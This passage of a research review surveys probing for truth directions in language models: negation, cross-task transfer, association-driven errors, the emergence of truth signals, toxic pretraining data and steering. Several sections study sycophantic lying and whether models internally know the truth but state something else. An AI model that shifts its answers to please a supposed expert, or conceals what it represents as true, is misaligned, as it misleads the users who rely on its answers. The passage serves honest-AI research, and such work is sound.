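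For example, suppose a vector has only two numbers. The first is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second is +2 if the city and country are closely associated and −2 if they aren't. One simple way to get a truth direction is to subtract the average vector of the false statements from the average vector of the true ones. The result is (2, 4) without negated statements and (2, 0) with them. The last two columns show each probe's score, where a positive number means "true".

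| Statement | Vector | Probe trained without "not" | Probe trained with and without "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Australia | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Australia | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |

The first probe mostly detects association, so it gets both negated statements wrong. The second has to rely on truth because association no longer predicts the label.

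Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that training on statements and their opposites helped probes generalize. In the larger Llama-2 models, probes trained only on statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their "smaller than" counterparts were more than 95 percent accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Shared topic or style is unlikely to explain this accuracy.

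Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes were just detecting likely text. Truth and likelihood are usually correlated, and the correlation was 0.85 for the city statements in Llama-2-70B. For the negated versions it was −0.63, because the model assigns the highest probability to France after "The city of Paris is not in". They trained a separate probe to distinguish likely from unlikely endings of nonfactual text. Where truth and likelihood were negatively correlated, this probe did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones, so the truth probes were detecting something more than likelihood.

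However, all the statements tested were simple and uncontroversial, so the tests could not distinguish truth from common belief. This difference matters for popular misconceptions, because a probe that detects common belief might classify the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis as true.

In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed that models use two directions, one for truth in general and one that reverses when a statement contains "not". Poulis and colleagues repeated this analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on statements without "not" had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38 percent of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10 percent. The two shares were equal at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, and the general direction dominated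 in the middle layers after it. A probe may therefore fail on negated statements only because the researchers read the wrong layer.

### New subjects, harder statements and other kinds of lie

Probes can fail to generalize even at a better layer. At layer 25, a probe trained on simple facts about cities also worked on negated facts and pairs of facts, but did poorly on statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." On lists of five cities, a probe trained on lists of two scored only 0.57, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The model's activations did contain information about whether the longer statements were true, but along a different direction from the one learned from the shorter lists.

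Other tests had similarly mixed results. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes transferred between sets of factual questions but often failed on other tasks. According to Poulis and colleagues, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes handled logical changes to a statement well but transferred less well to question-answering benchmarks. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that superficial changes to a statement's presentation made probes less accurate, even in models that usually answered the standard version correctly.

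Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile these results in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical behavior. Probes trained on one kind generally worked on the others, but they scored about 0.55, little better than guessing, on what the researchers call sycophantic lying. In this test, the model answered a science question, then saw it again with a note from a supposed expert who favored a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, the researchers counted that as a lie.

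A probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one, including sycophantic lying. So the activations contained a general truth direction, but probes trained on only one kind of truth did not find it. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have a range of truth directions, some general and some specific to a domain. However, a model that changes its answer in the sycophantic lying dataset may be treating the expert's opinion as evidence rather than lying, as with the group pressure that Xu and colleagues tested.

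Further training can also move these directions. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth (all except ethics) scored 0.74 at detecting sycophantic lying in both the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama base models, but 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. If an experimenter trains a probe before fine-tuning a model on labeled falsehoods and reuses it afterwards, a lower score may mean only that the direction has moved, so the experimenter would also need to train a new probe on the fine-tuned model.

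### Recall that looks like truth

Probes may also detect whether a model is recalling something about a subject, true or not. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* by dividing wrong answers into two groups. The first contains answers based on a strong association with the subject, such as a model's answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, where he in fact worked. The second contains answers with no such association behind them, such as a birthplace given for someone the model has no information about.

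To sort the answers, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the point where the model writes its answer. If this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer, they classified the error as driven by association. Of the 8,787 wrong answers from LLaMA-3-8B, 1,406 were of this kind. These errors made up 14 percent of all answers about well-known subjects, compared with 1 percent for the most obscure subjects.

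Methods that detect errors from a model's internal state worked well on errors without an association, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93. They scored only 0.48 to 0.69 on errors driven by association, for which the model's internal states looked much like those for correct answers.

Popular misconceptions are probably among the errors that are hard to detect, because a model trained on many pages linking knuckle cracking to arthritis learns a strong association between the two. Cheang and colleagues did not test misconceptions, but their result is a reason not to assume that a model already represents such claims as false.

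### Why false text might create a truth signal

The next-token loss does not measure truth, so the existence of truth directions is surprising. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that they arise because false statements tend to appear together. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat. If a model represents the first claim as false, it can predict the second one better.

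They looked for such clustering in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event certainly happened or certainly didn't. The annotators marked about 2.1 percent of the events as false. If these were scattered at random, the chance that two events from the same article were both false would be 0.0209², or 0.00044. The actual figure was 0.0009, about twice as high.

This is only indirect evidence about false claims. Labels of this kind record how a text presents an event, so even if an article accurately reports that a strike did not happen, the strike would be labeled false. The figure may therefore mainly show that articles about events that didn't happen mention several of them.

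To study the effect on a model, Ravfogel and colleagues generated sequences of two facts, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo". With probability ρ, both answers were correct. Otherwise, both were random, as in "France Lima Japan Oslo". The first pair therefore shows whether to expect the correct answer in the second.

The benefit of using this information follows from the loss on the last word. Suppose there are A possible answers, where A is very large, and the model has memorized all the facts:

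- If the model ignores the first pair, it should give the correct answer a probability of about ρ and every other answer (1 − ρ)/A. Its average loss is −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/A).
- If the model knows whether the sequence is true, it has no loss on true sequences and a loss of log A on false ones. Its average loss is (1 − ρ) log A.

Subtracting the second loss from the first removes A and leaves

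H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

With logarithms to base 2, this is the number of bits the model saves on the last word.

| Share of true sequences (ρ) | Bits saved |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 |

By this calculation, tracking truth helps a model most when half the sequences are false and not at all when all of them are true, so removing every false statement would also remove the training incentive to track truth.

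### Memorization first, truth later

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small one-layer transformer on such sequences, 99 percent of them true. It learned in two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches, it memorized the facts and gave the correct second answer a probability near 1 even after a false first pair. A probe started to separate true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences. At about the same time, the model began to give the correct answer a lower probability after a false pair.

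The order makes sense because a model can't recognize "France Lima" as false until it has learned that France goes with Paris. The simplest version of the model compares the two words by adding each word's stored answer to its vector and subtracting the word itself. "France" adds "Paris" and subtracts "France", and "Paris" does the reverse, so a true pair cancels out. "France Lima" leaves four terms in the vector: plus Paris, minus France, plus Peru and minus Lima.

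The model then rescales every vector to the same length (layer normalization). Suppose the rest of the vector has a length of 2 and includes a component of size 1 for "Tokyo", the correct second answer. After a true pair, rescaling the vector to a length of 1 leaves a Tokyo component of 0.5. After a false pair, four leftover terms of size 1 increase the length to √(4 + 4), or about 2.8, so the Tokyo component shrinks to 0.35. The leftover "Paris" component is just as large, so the model assigns Tokyo a lower probability. A probe can detect the difference in scale.

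The researchers repeated the experiment with short English sentences and ordinary small transformers and found the same two phases. They trained each model on a single relation, such as where people work, so the experiment did not test whether the signal carries over to other subjects.

They also examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of its pretraining on ordinary text. They gave each copy factual statements that followed either true or false ones. The table shows how often the model's top guess was correct, how well a probe could tell whether the preceding statements were true, and how much more uncertain the model was after false statements than after true ones.

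| Training step | Correct top guess | Probe AUROC | Extra uncertainty after false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The phases overlap here, with the probe improving while the model was still learning facts, perhaps because pretraining keeps introducing new ones. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that layer normalization creates the signal in Pythia, so large models may compute it differently.

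### Can true text be enough?

In the simplest model, a truth direction appeared even when every training sequence was true. In that case, the first pair doesn't help predict the second answer, and any trace of it takes up part of the rescaled vector. During training, the model learns the cancellation described above, which removes the trace. When researchers later give the model a false pair, the cancellation fails, and the true and false sequences separate.

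But that model had fixed attention, so it always gave equal weight to every word so far. When the researchers also trained the attention on purely true text, the model learned to attend only to the current word, which was an easier way to get rid of the first pair. It therefore never compared France with Lima, and no truth direction appeared. With 99.9 percent true sequences, the direction did appear, though later in training than with more falsehoods. The researchers' analysis of attention may explain why the direction didn't appear on purely true text, but it doesn't explain why so few falsehoods were enough to produce it.

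This is some of the best theoretical support for keeping false statements in training data, though it gives little reason to add more. Even carefully filtered web text probably contains more than one false statement per thousand, so a large model is likely to develop some truth signal anyway.

The signal also doesn't make a model more truthful by itself. The small model used it to predict falsehoods better, by moving probability away from the correct answer. Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar effect in Llama-3-8B, where the probability of the correct answer was about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. In their generated data, the "true" answer is the most frequent one for each subject, so a widely repeated misconception would count as true.

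Ravfogel and colleagues did not label any of the false sequences, so they did not test how labels affect the truth signal. A disclaimer before every false pair might weaken the signal, because the model could get the same benefit from the disclaimer alone. A verdict after the pair, as in a debunking article, should strengthen the signal.

### Toxic text and the representation of toxicity

The closest experiment on real pretraining data concerns toxicity rather than truth. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of unlabeled posts from 4chan, a largely unmoderated forum. The posts made up between 0 and 25 percent of each version's data.

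The researchers expected the toxic text to help because a network has to represent more features than its vectors have dimensions. Some features therefore share directions, and rare features may share the most. The researchers measured a feature's overlap as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other feature's direction. In a tiny transformer that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, the overlap for rare features fell as the researchers gave the model more examples of them.

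Researchers trained a probe for toxicity on each of Olmo-1B's attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between words. When 4chan text made up 25 percent of the model's training data, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average than when it had none. The average understates the change, because the number of heads with especially accurate probes also grew.

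Those heads matter for *steering*, which means adding a direction to a model's activations while it writes. Li and colleagues steered the 30 heads with the best probes away from toxicity. The table compares the model trained only on clean text with the one trained on 10 percent 4chan text. The toxicity scores run from 0 to 100 and are for continuations of prompts from two collections. The last column is the loss on ordinary web text, where a higher number means the model predicts that text less well.

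| Training text and steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean, weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan text made the model more toxic. With weak steering, that model was less toxic than the clean one at almost the same loss. Strong steering nearly eliminated toxicity on one collection but damaged ordinary prediction much more. The benefit peaked at around 10 percent 4chan text, and steered models trained on more than that became more toxic again.

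The toxic text also made DPO more effective. After DPO, the model pretrained on clean text scored 38.9 on ToxiGen, and the one pretrained with 10 percent 4chan text scored 27.5. This suggests that bad pretraining data can be useful if a developer plans to train against it later.

For comparison, Li and colleagues included two methods that label toxicity in the pretraining text, much like conditional training. On ToxiGen, where lower is better, these scored 19.0 and 22.0, while the unlabeled 10 percent model scored 29.1 with an ordinary instruction to avoid toxicity. They did worse than that model on Real Toxicity Prompts, at 30.1 and 28.3 compared with 24.8. The methods differ in more than the labels, so these figures don't show whether labeling the 4chan posts would have helped.

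It is unclear whether these findings apply to falsehoods, which are harder than toxicity to recognize from wording alone. A filter had also removed much of the toxic content from the clean text, so such content was rare before the toxic posts were added. False statements are common in ordinary web text, so adding more may do less to separate them from true ones.

### When probes and answers disagree

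Even a clear internal signal helps a user only if it affects the answer. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared probes with the models' own answers to questions that had two options. In one example, a model gave "yes" a probability of 70 percent when asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer, while a probe on its activations rated that answer 90 percent likely to be wrong. These are the accuracies for GPT-J, a model with about 6 billion parameters:

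| Method | BoolQ (general questions) | SciQ (science exams) | CREAK (factual claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Weighted average of both | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

Some researchers had described such gaps as deception, in which the model internally represents the truth but states something else. Liu and colleagues found few such cases. In most disagreements, the probe or the model was unsure. Often the probe did better only because it was less overconfident, and on many questions the model was right and the probe was not. Only CREAK had a sizable number of cases in which the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong, and the probe made many errors there too.

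The comparison also favored the probes because they were trained on labeled examples, while the models answered without being given any. When the researchers fine-tuned the smaller GPT2-XL on correct answers, it beat a probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, and lost by 1.7 points on BoolQ. So a probe's advantage doesn't always mean that the model has knowledge ordinary training couldn't bring out.

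More recent models can also make a sound judgment but express it badly. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models with 7 to 14 billion parameters whether a proposed answer was correct. A probe trained on this question had an AUROC of 0.815. When they asked whether the answer was incorrect, the same probe's AUROC fell to 0.650, and the models' own verdicts scored only 0.665.

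Jang and colleagues compared the activations for the same proposed answer under different instructions to find out what had changed. Most of the differences lay along a few directions, typically eight. When they removed those directions from the probe, its score on the reversed question recovered to 0.802. The models therefore still encoded most of the information about which answers were correct but did not express it well under the new wording. The same method raised the score from 0.504 to 0.827 for judging whether one statement follows from another, and from 0.480 to 0.891 for judging whether a reply is safe.

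A study of labeled falsehoods could therefore reach the wrong conclusion if it used only one measure. Training might improve a model's verdicts by teaching it the required format, without changing its internal judgment. It might also improve the judgment without improving the answers, much as the models Kanaan and colleagues tested acted on notices they had rated as untrustworthy.

### Steering toward the truth

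If a model represents truth but doesn't use it, shifting its activations along a truth direction might make it more truthful. Marks and Tegmark tested this by asking Llama-2-13B to label statements about Spanish words as true or false while they shifted its activations. The shift from false to true scored 0.85 on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels false statements as true with the confidence it normally has for true ones. The reverse shift scored 0.97.

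These figures are for a direction calculated by subtracting averages. A direction from a standard probe with the same training data scored only 0.33 and 0.52, though the two directions classified statements about equally well. A probe can therefore find a direction that predicts truth but affects the model's verdict much less than another direction does.

A direction can also have a large effect without representing truth. The direction that separated likely from unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54, even though it was a poor guide to truth in general. Changing the label a model gives to a statement is also easier than making the model answer questions correctly. Ravfogel and colleagues found that steering Llama-3-8B toward truth tended to raise the probability of the correct answer after misleading sentences, but they tested only one relation, between people and the languages they speak.

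The effects were much smaller on ordinary factual questions. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 questions and measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to a wrong answer's. Steering along directions specific to one domain raised this ratio by about 5 percent on average. Steering along the general truth direction, which was the best at detecting falsehoods across domains, lowered it by about 7 percent. The gains came mostly on questions where the model already strongly favored the correct answer, so steering reinforced existing knowledge more than it corrected mistakes.

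Fine-tuning on labeled mistakes has a related problem. Cheang and colleagues trained models to refuse questions they had answered wrongly and keep answering those they had got right. The models learned to refuse 82 percent of the questions they had got wrong when the errors did not come from a strong association, but only 33 percent when they did, because the internal representations of those errors were too similar to those of correct answers. This is another reason to train models on corrections and not just on refusals.
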